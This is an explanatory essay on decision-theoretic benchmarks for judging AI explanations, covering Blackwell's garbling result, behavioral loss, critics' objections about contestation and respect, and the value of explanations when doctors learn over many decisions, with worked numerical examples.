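# What rational benchmarks for AI explanations leave out: learning, error detection, contestation and accountability

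## What does a single-decision rational benchmark measure?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. An explanation might be a heat map over a chest X-ray that the model has classified, a score for how much each feature pushed the prediction up or down (as in the widely used methods LIME and SHAP), or a few similar past cases. A doctor may hope that an explanation will help her make a better decision or teach her something that carries over to the next patient. An engineer may hope to notice that the model has started to fail, and an applicant whom a bank has turned down may want grounds for an appeal. Regulators hope that explanations will make companies answerable for the systems they deploy.

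Researchers disagree about how to evaluate explanations. Many evaluations test only whether users find an explanation intuitive or whether it matches the model's internal workings. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) instead judges an explanation by how much it could improve a stated decision. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which adding an explanation to AI advice did not significantly improve people's decisions. Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement the task allowed. A rational benchmark shows this by giving the payoff an ideal decision-maker would get on the same task with the same information.

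### The decision problem and the ideal agent

A decision problem has four parts: the actions the decision-maker can take, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each combination of action and state, and a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of state and signal. A signal is whatever the decision-maker sees before acting, which can include the features of the case, a model's prediction and an explanation.

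Suppose a clinician must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease that half of such patients have. Her reading of the X-ray is right 70% of the time, and a model's prediction is right 90% of the time. Each rate is the same for ill and healthy patients, and the errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong on X-rays she misreads. The payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected payoff is the share of decisions that are correct. Assume also that the X-ray contains no information about the disease beyond what her reading and the model's prediction capture.

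An ideal agent who knows only the prior, the 50% base rate, can do no better than 0.50. This is the rational baseline:

$$R_\varnothing = \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[u(a,s)]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ a state and $u$ the payoff. With a signal $V$, the same agent reaches the rational benchmark:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\mid v}\,[u(a,s)]\Big]$$

For each possible value $v$ of the signal, the agent uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each state, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. In the clinician's case, the signal has four possible values. The benchmark is the average of these highest expected payoffs, weighted by how often each signal occurs. The agent knows the joint distribution exactly and makes no mistakes.

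| Her reading | Model's prediction | How often | Chance of disease | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disease | disease | 33% | 95.5% | treat |
| healthy | disease | 17% | 79.4% | treat |
| disease | healthy | 17% | 20.6% | do not treat |
| healthy | healthy | 33% | 4.5% | do not treat |

The ideal agent follows the model every time and is right 90% of the time, so the benchmark is 0.90. Information gain is the benchmark minus the baseline, which here is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

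Her reading would be worth 0.20 on its own, but it is worth nothing once she has the prediction. It makes the agent more or less sure but never changes what she does, so it cannot change her payoff. The same reading can become valuable under different payoffs, though. If a missed illness is five times as bad as a needless treatment, the agent should treat whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in six, which now includes films where only the human reading points to disease. The expected loss per patient then falls from 0.30 with the prediction alone to 0.26 with both.

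Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, introduced the pairing of baseline and benchmark for experiments on charts. In their example, a person decides whether to salt a car park before a night that may freeze. Salting needlessly loses 10 points, and failing to salt on a freezing night loses 100. The mean forecast low is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies from day to day. Without a chart, the ideal agent never salts and expects to lose 7.96 points. A chart of the uncertainty reduces the expected loss to 5.69, while a chart of the mean alone leaves it at 7.96, however well it is designed. They also converted points into pay at a plausible rate and found that an ideal participant would earn about 2% to 3% more by consulting the uncertainty chart than by ignoring it, which is a weak incentive to look. Researchers can calculate all these figures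 before recruiting participants.

### Why an explanation adds nothing for the ideal agent

If the ideal agent also receives a heat map that a program computed from the film and the model's prediction, her benchmark is still 0.90. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation is a fixed function of the features and the prediction, an ideal agent who already has both gains nothing from it, whatever the decision.

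The proof uses the idea of garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other without knowing the true state. For example, a summary of a weather forecast is a garbling of the forecast, and so is a copy with some of the numbers randomly changed. Garbling can lose information about the state but can't create any. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, it can only pull the posterior toward the prior.

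The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that this ordering matches usefulness, in the sense that an ideal agent does at least as well with signal A as with signal B in every decision problem if and only if B is a garbling of A. The "if" direction is simple, because someone who holds A can garble it to obtain B and then do whatever the best user of B would do. The converse is harder to prove. Perez-Richet (2017), in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem*, proves a version in which better information in the garbling sense is equivalent to a larger set of attainable combinations of action and state.

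To prove the result about explanations, we only need to apply the easy direction twice. $X$ denotes the features, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Z$ the explanation.

1. An agent who has all three can throw the explanation away. The pair $(X, \hat{Y})$ is therefore a garbling of the triple, and $R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} \ge R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$.
2. An agent who has only the pair can compute the explanation, because $Z$ is a function of $X$ and $\hat{Y}$. Given the film and the prediction, the probability of any particular heat map is 1 or 0, and it is the same whether the patient is ill or healthy. So the triple is also a garbling of the pair, and $R_{X \cup \hat{Y}} \ge R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z}$.
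3. Both inequalities hold at once only if the two benchmarks are equal.

In the example, the heat map does not change any of the four probabilities in the table. The same reasoning applies to an explanation method that involves randomness, provided that the random draws are unrelated to the patient's true condition.

The argument depends on the assumption that the agent already has the inputs. If the heat map goes to somebody who sees the prediction but not the film, it may contain new information. The same argument implies that an ideal agent with the film has no use for the model either, since the model computes its prediction from the film. Guo and colleagues state this corollary themselves. Nobody concludes from it that diagnostic models are useless. The ideal agent can do any computation without effort, so writing the film's meaning underneath it would tell her nothing new.

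Hullman, one of the three, says more plainly in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that the rational agent gets "no value at all" from explanations of this kind, though they can still help people. Anyone who shows a person an explanation is assuming that the person falls short of the rational ideal.

### How an explanation can help someone who is not ideal

Behavioral loss is the gap between the benchmark and what people achieve with the same signal. Suppose the clinician follows the model only half the time when it contradicts her. The two agree on 66% of patients, and on 63% they agree and are right. They disagree on the other 34%, where the model is right for 27% and she is right for 7%. Following the model in half of these cases makes her right for another 17% of patients, or 80% overall, so her behavioral loss is 0.10. Now suppose that a heat map leads her to side with the model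 in 80% of disagreements. She is then right 86% of the time. The heat map reduced her behavioral loss by 0.06 without adding any information about the disease.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect agent whom an explanation could help in this way. A misinformed agent sees only a blurred version of the features. An explanation helps her if seeing how the prediction and explanation together relate to the disease takes less effort than working out the same relation from the raw image. A misoptimizing agent has accurate beliefs but chooses noisily, picking the better action more often than the worse one but not reliably. She can compare the features the heat map highlights with the ones she thinks should matter, estimate how likely this prediction is to be correct, and rely on it accordingly.

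They add an uninformed agent, whom such explanations cannot help. She does not know how features or predictions relate to the disease, so she has nothing to compare the heat map with. An explanation could help her only if it directly contained information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. These agents are theoretical, and Guo and colleagues do not fit them to anyone's behavior.

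Other work divides the loss differently. Wu and colleagues distinguish between belief loss, where people fail to tell informative signals apart, and optimization loss, where people have taken in the information but act on it badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between reliance loss, caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, caused by following it in the wrong cases. The clinician's shortfall is all reliance loss. She follows the model too rarely, but every disagreement favors it equally, so she can't be following it in the wrong cases.

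Extra information can also make people worse off. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice into the value of its information beyond what the person already knows and a behavioral penalty for using it badly. Advice hurts when the penalty exceeds the value. The paper's main case is correlation neglect, as when a physician treats the AI's recommendation as a fresh opinion although it draws on test results she has already weighed, and so counts the evidence twice. In the model, weak AI advice that overlaps moderately with her knowledge leaves her worse off than no advice. This can't happen to an ideal agent, who can always ignore a signal. The result is theoretical and concerns recommendations, but it seems a doctor could make the same mistake with an explanation that repeats evidence she has already counted.

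### Three values of an explanation

With the benchmark in hand, Guo and colleagues define three quantities.

The theoretic value is the benchmark with the features minus the baseline, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, which is 0.40 in the clinician's case. The explanation $Z$ does not appear in the formula, so LIME, SHAP and a blank page all get the same score. This follows from the garbling result. An explanation can at most help someone extract what the features already contain, and that amount depends on the task. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that if the ideal agent barely gains from looking at individual cases, the task is poorly suited to testing any explanation method.

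To compare methods, one can split the theoretic value into two parts. The independent part, $R_Z - R_\varnothing$, is what the ideal agent would gain from seeing only the explanation, and the contextual part, $R_X - R_Z$, is the further gain available from the features. Guo and colleagues caution that a method with a larger independent part does not necessarily work better with real people.

The human-complementary value is $R_X - R_{A^H}$, where $A^H$ is the decisions people make without the explanation. The researcher gives the ideal agent those decisions as a signal and measures how much the features would add. For the clinician who is right 80% of the time, the value is 0.10. The method assumes that any information people use will show up as variation in their decisions. The researcher can check whether people know things that are not in the recorded features by testing whether their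 decisions add anything to the features, and raise the benchmark if they do.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, used a closely related quantity to build an explanation. They adapted SHAP to highlight the features that add the most to the information people's own decisions already reflect. In a crowdsourced experiment, participants who saw this explanation alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more, compared with deciding alone, than participants who saw only ordinary SHAP.

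The behavioral value is the difference an explanation actually makes, ideally measured in a randomized experiment. For the clinician it was 0.06. It can be negative, and it can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by always making the best fixed choice. Guo and colleagues treat that as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling participants the base rate might have helped them as much.

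They recommend estimating the three in the order given here, so that nobody runs a user study on a task with nothing to gain.

### A medical example

Their running example uses MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. The decision is whether to perform an invasive biopsy for cardiac dysfunction, whose presence they inferred from two blood tests. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless one scores 0, and not doing a biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, which they interpreted as room for explanations to help. Of four explanation types, the two that showed similar past cases had more independent value than LIME and SHAP, but all four were well below 0.12.

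The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. If both figures are right, the human decisions contained almost no information beyond the prior. However, Guo and colleagues generated those decisions by applying a rule to labels from radiology reports, not by recording doctors' choices about whether to biopsy. The example shows how to do the calculation, but I would not draw conclusions about radiologists from it.

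Estimating a benchmark from images is also difficult because almost every X-ray is unique. An agent who learned from the data directly could memorize the answer for each film and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar films into clusters and keeping a clustering only if the agent does about as well on held-out cases as on the cases she learned from. The benchmark then applies to the clusters, and they warn that if participants see the original images instead, it may no longer be an upper limit on their performance.

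### Two user studies, reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues then went back to two published experiments and also ran a simulated audit of a model trained on toxic text. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The payoff in both experiments is accuracy.

Explanations improved accuracy on the deception task, by 0.10 for heat maps (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13) and by 0.08 for similar examples. Without explanations, people beat the baseline by only about 0.1, a fifth of the theoretic value, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The theoretic value is therefore near 0.5, which for a yes-or-no question means that the ideal agent is almost never wrong. That seems high for spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants presumably read the reviews themselves,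 not clusters of them, so the warning about ceilings applies here too.

A third condition used a heat map that highlighted words at random. It raised accuracy by 0.07, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.10 that overlaps the one for real heat maps. Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake, so its benefit must come from a change in how people used the review or the prediction, perhaps because they read more carefully. This is consistent with the framework, in which the only effect of explanations is to reduce behavioral loss. It also means that a positive behavioral value is weak evidence that the explanation's content caused the improvement.

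In the sentiment task, the effects of four explanation types ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Only one had an interval clearly away from zero: explaining both possible labels made people slightly worse at judging beer reviews. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, with a partial exception for one type on book reviews. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the null result. I think this claims a little too much, because the quantity near zero was the independent complementary value, which measures only what the explanation adds by itself. By their own account, an explanation can also help people use information in the features, and in the medical example the independent values were low while the room for improvement was large. Two studies, both examined after the fact, are also weak evidence that the method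 can forecast results.

### What this version holds fixed

The benchmark in all of these cases describes a single choice by one decision-maker. The payoff arrives once, and nothing the clinician learns from one patient's heat map counts toward the next. The patient appears as a state to guess correctly, and nobody reviews the decision afterwards. Neither restriction comes from Blackwell's theorem. *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) gives a proof that extends to information arriving over time and to information spread among several people.

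The ideal agent also knows the joint distribution of signals and states, which doesn't change. She knows that the model is right 90% of the time, so she has no reason to wonder whether it has broken. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues sketch a wider problem in which a developer uses explanations to debug a model and the action is choosing a new model, but they don't estimate a value for this problem.

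Finally, the researcher fixes the payoffs before anyone looks at an explanation. Guo and colleagues loosen this somewhat for cases where it is unclear, for example, how much worse a missed disease is than a needless biopsy. The researcher can then compute the gain under a family of payoff functions and report the smallest gain. The benchmark still requires at least one payoff function, and Wu and colleagues rule out studies in which the experimenter cannot define a correct response, such as one that asks how a chart makes people feel.

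## What do critics say it leaves out?

The complaint that formal measures don't capture the purpose of explanations is older than the rational benchmark. It goes back to two papers on why people want interpretable models, meaning models that people can understand.

### Where the objection comes from

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that the usual metrics for scoring models need only the predictions and the correct answers. He inferred that people who still ask for an interpretation want something those scores leave out. He traced the demand to a mismatch between the formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, and the real consequences of using the model. For example, a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but its developers usually can't optimize for ethics or legality directly. He wrote that interpretations serve objectives "that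 we deem important but struggle to model formally".

A mismatch also arises under distribution shift, when a model is used on cases that differ from its training data. Lipton takes an example from Caruana and colleagues, a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which matched the records because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would get less care and the prediction would stop being true.

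Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, attributed the need for interpretability to "incompleteness" in how a problem is formalized, which they distinguished from uncertainty. An operator may be unsure where a missile is, but she can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. When a formalization is incomplete, something that matters has been left out, so nobody has quantified it.

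They gave five illustrations:

- A scientist wants knowledge but has no complete way of stating what would count as knowledge.
- Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- A lender wants to avoid discrimination, including kinds it has not thought of.
- A clinical system aims to control cholesterol and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, conflict in ways that nobody fully understands.

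In each case, they argued, an explanation is one way to make the effects of the gap visible.

The benchmark's ideal agent is often uncertain, but her problem is never incomplete, because she has the full list of states and the right probability for each. If Doshi-Velez and Kim are correct, the benchmark measures the value of explanations in a situation where people don't need them. They wrote that a well-studied and validated problem needs no explanation, even if the system is imperfect. Similarly, Lipton wrote that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model needs no interpretation. Both papers are therefore compatible with the result that an explanation computed from the case and the prediction adds nothing for the ideal agent, but they place the need for explanations in other situations.

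Both papers predate the rational benchmark, so neither criticizes it, and neither opposes measurement. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted experiments on real tasks to test, for example, whether people using an explanation find more errors or discriminate less.

A decision problem also fixes part of the mismatch Lipton describes, because its payoffs can penalize a missed illness more than a needless treatment, which plain accuracy can't do. The demand for interpretation that he points to is evidence that people want something beyond the score, but it doesn't follow that an interpretation will give it to them.

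### What the benchmark's authors claim and concede

Guo and colleagues hold that explanations "are valuable insofar as they improve an agent's expected decision performance". They intend this standard to apply to any use case in which a true state of the world can be defined and the decision-maker is uncertain about that state when she acts.

Their examples go beyond the clinician. In the debugging problem, the payoff is the repaired model's accuracy on new test data. In an auditing problem, a researcher tries to work out which bias in the training data made a language model sycophantic, and scores 1 for naming the right bias and 0 otherwise. The 2025 version of the paper also covered recourse, which means helping people get a better decision after a bad one. In Hullman's blog post about that version, the decision-maker in the recourse task is an applicant who was refused a loan because of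 a model's prediction and must decide whether to put effort into changing some aspect of the application.

The debugging example is a smaller concession than it seems. An ideal developer who knows how inputs and labels relate already knows the best possible model, so an explanation of the old one can't improve her choice. An explanation could help only a developer who falls short of the ideal, as in the clinician's case. Auditing is different because the auditor doesn't know what the developers trained the model on, and an explanation might contain evidence about that.

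The June 2025 version had a section on alternative views, which ended by conceding that some decisions fit the framework badly. The 2026 version, listed in the program of the machine learning conference ICML, has no such section. Its main text ends with a dispute over whether an explanation must let the user verify the AI's recommendation. It still allows for badly specified problems, mostly through the calculation over a family of payoff functions. The section may have been dropped because the 2026 version is mainly about methods, while Hullman's post presents the 2025 version as a position paper. The omission isn't evidence that the three have changed their minds.

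### The exchange under the blog post

The most direct objections to the benchmark are informal reader comments on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, and they include no data.

One reader doubted that explanations are useful only if they improve performance on the task. In decision support, a human professional is legally and morally responsible for the outcome, and "the model was 99.9% accurate in validation" is a poor excuse when something goes wrong. It can therefore be rational for a radiologist to refuse an opaque tool that is more accurate than the average expert. She might use a tool whose reasoning she could review, and the reader thought this could be worthwhile even if that tool made somewhat worse decisions.

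Suppose that radiologists alone are right 70% of the time, an opaque tool 90% and an explainable tool 85%, and that everyone who accepts a tool follows it. If all radiologists accept the explainable tool, 85% of decisions are correct. The opaque tool beats that only if more than three quarters of them accept it. The reader's argument therefore depends on how much more often radiologists accept the explainable tool, which would have to be measured. A second reader questioned the premise because responsibility is hard to assign. If a car's brakes fail, a court may have to decide whether the driver or the manufacturer is responsible, and the answer is less clear when a model has given a loan a 65% chance of default.

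Another commenter found the usual case for explainable AI cold, as if researchers were looking for ways "to finesse the irrational meat-agents into following the algorithmic recommendations". The commenter wanted something like the Belmont Report, which sets out ethical principles for research on human subjects in the United States, including respect for persons. In the commenter's view, judging somebody with a black box is at least a minor violation of that principle, because it imposes a value system on them, and an explanation might reduce the harm.

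The same reader argued that we may owe people an explanation even when it makes their decisions worse by the benchmark's measure. For example, an AI counselor might accurately advise a student not to major in physics because she would be more likely to regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might major in it anyway out of indignation, because they care about more than their own chance of regret. Similarly, a loan officer might approve an applicant whom the AI rejected if the explanation was that the applicant has less job security because they are trans.

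The commenter's last case is weaker. In it, an AI advises a surgeon against operating because she is inexperienced, and she operates anyway. The patient bears the risk and might draw the opposite conclusion from the same explanation. The commenter did recognize that the case raises a question about who receives the explanation.

Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover their value "when we expect that the decision problem may be misspecified", and said the paper's last paragraph was about this. She added that it would be nice if the vaguer work on explainable AI were vague because it was exploring such cases, but as far as she could tell, researchers were struggling to state clear goals even for problems suited to optimization. This is a fair criticism of the field, but it doesn't answer the commenter's point about respect. Calling a problem misspecified assumes that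 a correct specification exists, and the commenter had also proposed separately measuring whether people feel that the AI respected their time and situation.

### Published work

There is plenty of published criticism of explanation research, but none of it seems to address these benchmarks directly. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a recent position paper, argues that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows", partly because of unclear problem formulations and underspecified evaluation objectives. Guo and colleagues make much the same general complaint about the field.

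Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whether a method for explaining a model is appropriate depends on what it should explain, to whom and for what goal, and that we ought to adopt a method if and only if it furthers that end. He imagines a loan applicant with an interest in machine learning who may want to know both why the bank refused her and how the system works, and who would then need two different explanations.

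Buchholz applies this to counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if, say, her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Their proponents gave them several goals, including helping people contest a decision and showing them how to get a different one, which is known as recourse. Buchholz thinks they are suitable for contesting but not for recourse. He cites an argument by Karimi and colleagues that they ignore causal relationships in the world, so an applicant who follows the advice may still not get the loan. Hullman's post lists recourse among its tasks but leaves out contesting, the goal Buchholz thinks counterfactuals are suited to.

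His account was not written as an objection to the benchmark, and Guo and colleagues cite it among the calls for a more practical approach. It is broader than the benchmark because its goals don't have to be choices with payoffs. But it provides no quantities, so if two methods both further the goal, it supports both and gives no way to determine which is better or by how much.

### Too small a problem, or no possible problem?

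An objection can mean that the benchmark was given too small a problem. In that case, somebody could write down the missing actions, states, payoffs or people, and the explanation would show an information gain in this richer decision problem or reduce behavioral loss there. Or it can mean that no problem would do, because nobody can write down what is missing or because the value of the explanation doesn't depend on any choice. The objections so far can be sorted by the assumption they attack:

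| Assumption | What it leaves out | Directed at this benchmark? | Would a larger problem help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | Learning, as when a homework hint improves a later test (Doshi-Velez and Kim's example) | No | Yes, by counting later choices |
| A known model | Shifts like the one in Lipton's pneumonia case | No | Yes, if somebody can name the possible shift |
| A known model | Failures that nobody has thought of | No | Doubtful |
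| One party | A professional who may have to justify herself in court | Yes, in the comments | Yes, by adding the court and her liability |
| One party | Respect for the person being judged | Yes, in the comments | Probably not |
| Fixed payoffs | Values beyond the stated payoff, as in the physics case | Yes, in the comments | Yes, if the person can state them |

The physics case shows how much the size of the problem can matter. Suppose the counselor correctly predicts a 60% chance of regret in physics and 40% in another subject, and the payoff is 1 for no regret and 0 for regret. Among students who get this advice, the risk in physics comes from mistreatment for half and from a poor fit with the course for the other half. The chances of regret are the same in both groups.

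Without an explanation, a student chooses the other subject and expects 0.60. If she learns the reason and chooses physics whenever the reason is mistreatment, she expects 0.40 in that group and 0.60 in the other, which averages 0.50. A researcher would record that the explanation lowered her expected value by 0.10.

If she also gets a payoff of 0.30 for standing up to a department that mistreats women, physics is worth 0.70 to her in the mistreatment group and 0.40 in the other. Without the explanation, physics averages 0.55, so she still chooses the other subject for 0.60. With the explanation, she can choose physics when mistreatment is the reason and the other subject when it isn't, for an expected payoff of 0.65. The explanation now has an information gain of 0.05, although she behaves just as she did before. This is consistent with the garbling result, because she sees the counselor's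 advice and not the data behind it.

The standard reply to doubts about payoffs would miss this gain. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on the same blog, advises looking at a class of utility functions or comparing a few plausible ones, since decision theory is "a method, not a description of total reality". That works when people disagree about how bad regret is. But here the explanation gives no information about regret beyond the prediction, so its measured gain is zero for every payoff that depends only on the choice of subject and whether she regrets it. To capture the gain, the researcher has to add the reason for the regret to the list of states.

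Hullman also warns that many user studies give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then grade them by another. The physics student would look like one of these participants, but explaining the rule to her more carefully wouldn't help, because she should be judged by her own payoff.

The invented 0.30 also illustrates a risk in the critics' position. The explanation adds no value if standing up to the department is worth less than 0.20 to the student. If critics can add payoffs after a disappointing result, they can make any explanation look valuable. For example, a payoff for reproducing a heat map from memory would make every heat map valuable. So Guo and colleagues' demand that researchers specify the task is partly justified here, and a critic who blames a result on too narrow a problem should say what is missing and how to score it before the next study. Hullman accepts that the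 choice of problem remains subjective.

Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to add to the problem. A bank that has never considered some kind of bias assigns it no probability at all, not even a low one, a condition known as unawareness. We could add a state called "something else is wrong" and guess its probability, but we couldn't say how well each action would turn out in that state, so the expected payoffs would remain undefined.

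An experimenter can partly get around this by knowing more than the participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested building collections of realistic tasks, including cases of discrimination in lending where a system's output has to help a lawyer decide. The experimenter knows the right answer, so they can score the participants' decisions. But the method only covers biases that the experimenter thought of.

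Respect for persons raises a different problem. The benchmark gives a signal value only if it can change what somebody does, but the commenter argued that a person may be owed a reason whether or not she acts on it. A researcher could add a payoff for receiving a reason, but the benchmark would then just return the number the researcher had put in. Asking people whether they felt respected, as the commenter suggested, would at least produce new information, though people may also feel respected by a false explanation. Lipton raised a related worry about the legal right to an explanation, saying it is an open question how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing".

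## How can learning over many decisions be valued?

A doctor who studies a model's heat map may read later films better. She could be learning which features of a film are associated with the disease, or how far to trust the model. The first is easier to value, because we can assume the model is sound and consider only what she learns about the disease.

### Repetition alone changes nothing

Suppose the clinician with the 90% accurate model sees 100 patients. An ideal agent would follow the model every time and be right about 90 times, with or without a heat map for each film. In the framework of Guo and colleagues, this agent knows the joint distribution from the start, so she has nothing to learn from seeing more patients. The garbling argument also applies to the whole series, since anyone with the 100 films and predictions can produce the 100 heat maps.

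An explanation can have value for future decisions only if the agent has something to learn. Suppose a film can show a shadow at the base of the lung, near the heart, or both. Each shadow appears on half of all films, independently of the other. One of them matches the disease 90% of the time and the other is irrelevant. The clinician thinks each is equally likely to be the relevant one. The model was trained on thousands of films she never saw, and it predicts disease exactly when the relevant shadow is present. She knows that the model is right 90% of the time but not which shadow it uses. The heat map marks the place that determined the prediction, whether or not there is a shadow there.

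Today she follows the prediction and is right 90% of the time, with or without the heat map. Tomorrow the model is unavailable and she has to read a film alone. If she saw the heat map, she knows which shadow matters and is right 90% of the time.

Even without the heat map, she may have worked out which shadow the model uses. Half of all films show exactly one shadow, and on those she can tell from the prediction. The other half show both or neither, and she learns nothing from them. If today's film was one of these, she will be right tomorrow on 90% of the films where the two places agree and 50% of those where they differ, or 70% overall. Her accuracy without the heat map is therefore 80%, the average of this 70% and the 90% she reaches when she knows which shadow the model uses. The heat map adds 0.10 to tomorrow's expected payoff.

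This is consistent with the garbling result, whose proof assumes that the agent could compute the heat map from the film and the prediction. She can do that only if she knows the model's rule. When a film shows both shadows, the film and the prediction together do not determine which one the heat map will mark, so the heat map gives her a fact that came from the training data.

The lesson has no value if she still has the model tomorrow, because she would follow it again. Its value also fades if she finds out each patient's true condition, since she would gradually work out the answer herself. The heat map's advantage falls from 0.10 for the first patient she sees alone to 0.06 for the second.

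### Immediate gain and continuation value

We can write the value of an explanation $Z$ in any round as the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}-R_{X\cup\hat Y}}_{\text{immediate gain}}\;+\;\delta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[C(b_Z)-C(b_\varnothing)\big]}_{\text{change in continuation value}}$$

The immediate gain is the information gain from the first section. Here $b_Z$ is what the person will know after this round if she sees the explanation, and $b_\varnothing$ is what she will know if she doesn't. The continuation value $C(b)$ is the expected payoff of all her later decisions if she starts them knowing $b$. It equals the expected payoff of the next decision plus the discounted continuation value after that one. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next round counts compared with this one.

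In the example, the immediate gain is 0. With one later patient and $\delta = 0.9$, the explanation is worth 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. With two later patients it is worth about 0.14.

Neither part can be negative for an ideal agent, but either can be when we replace the benchmarks with the payoffs a real person would actually get. For example, an explanation may confuse her today and help her next month, or the reverse.

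### A doctor who learns from the tests she orders

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) model this trade-off mathematically in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. A doctor estimates each patient's risk of a bacterial infection. The true risk is a weighted sum of independent test results. An algorithm knows the true weights $a_i$ and chooses which tests the doctor runs, but the doctor estimates the risk with her own weights $h_i$. For any test she doesn't run, she assumes an average result.

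Her expected squared error, which the model treats as the loss, has a simple form:

$$\text{loss} = (c-\bar c)^2+\sum_{\text{hidden}} a_i^2+\sum_{\text{shown}}(a_i-h_i)^2$$

The first term is her error about the average patient, which is zero in their example. Each hidden test adds the square of its true weight to the total, because she misses that much information. Each shown test adds the square of her mistake about its weight. A test is worth showing for a single patient only if her mistake is smaller than the weight itself. For a positive weight, this means that $h_i$ lies between 0 and $2a_i$.

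Their example has three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Loss if hidden | Loss if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the best choice is to show tests 2 and 3, which gives a loss of 0.0925. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so badly that she does better without it. An algorithm that ignored her beliefs would show all three tests, and the loss would be 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 she would get with no tests.

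Now suppose she sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm keeps showing tests 2 and 3, she corrects her small mistake about test 3 and the loss falls to 0.09 per patient. It stays there because she never learns the weight of test 1. If the algorithm shows all three, she makes a large error with the first patient and none afterwards.

| Patients so far | Total loss, tests 2 and 3 | Total loss, all three tests |
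|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.2525 |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |
| 10 | 0.9025 | 0.2525 |

In the formula, adding test 1 has an immediate gain of −0.16 and improves every later round by 0.09, so teaching is ahead in total from the third patient on. A single-decision benchmark measures only the immediate loss.

### Patience and speed of learning

If rounds continue indefinitely with a discount factor $\delta$, adding test 1 is worthwhile when $0.09\,\delta/(1-\delta)$ exceeds 0.16, that is, when $\delta$ is above 0.64. Noti and colleagues call $\delta$ the algorithm's patience, but point out that it can also stand for the chance of another round. In that case, showing test 1 is worthwhile if the expected total number of patients is more than about 2.8.

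The slower she learns, the higher $\delta$ has to be. If each use of a test removes only half of her remaining mistake, $\delta$ has to exceed about 0.70. If each use removes a tenth, $\delta$ has to exceed about 0.90, which corresponds to more than ten patients.

Noti and colleagues prove that both patterns hold in general. As patience rises, the best set of tests becomes more informative, and beyond some level of patience it is the most informative set that the limit on tests allows. A doctor who learns faster gets a set at least as informative as the set a slower learner gets.

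They also prove that at least one optimal policy shows the same set of tests in every round. Surprisingly, then, starting with familiar tests and adding difficult ones later can't do better than the best fixed set. Roughly, if showing the familiar set once more before switching is worthwhile, doing so again next time is even more worthwhile, because by then the doctor has got better at reading the familiar tests but no better at the ones she hasn't seen.

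An algorithm that gives little weight to future decisions adapts to what the doctor already understands, so it hides the best test if she would misread it. Noti and colleagues see no formal line between simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating her, and they think people would object more to this when the less informative tests are costly or invasive.

### From choosing tests to explaining predictions

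The algorithm in this model decides which features the doctor sees, whereas an explanation usually leaves every feature in view and directs her attention to some of them. Noti and colleagues mention the connection with explainable AI but do not model explanations, so applying their result to heat maps is an inference. The inference is most plausible for a doctor who ignores whatever the heat map does not highlight, because highlighting an unfamiliar region would then work much like showing her test 1.

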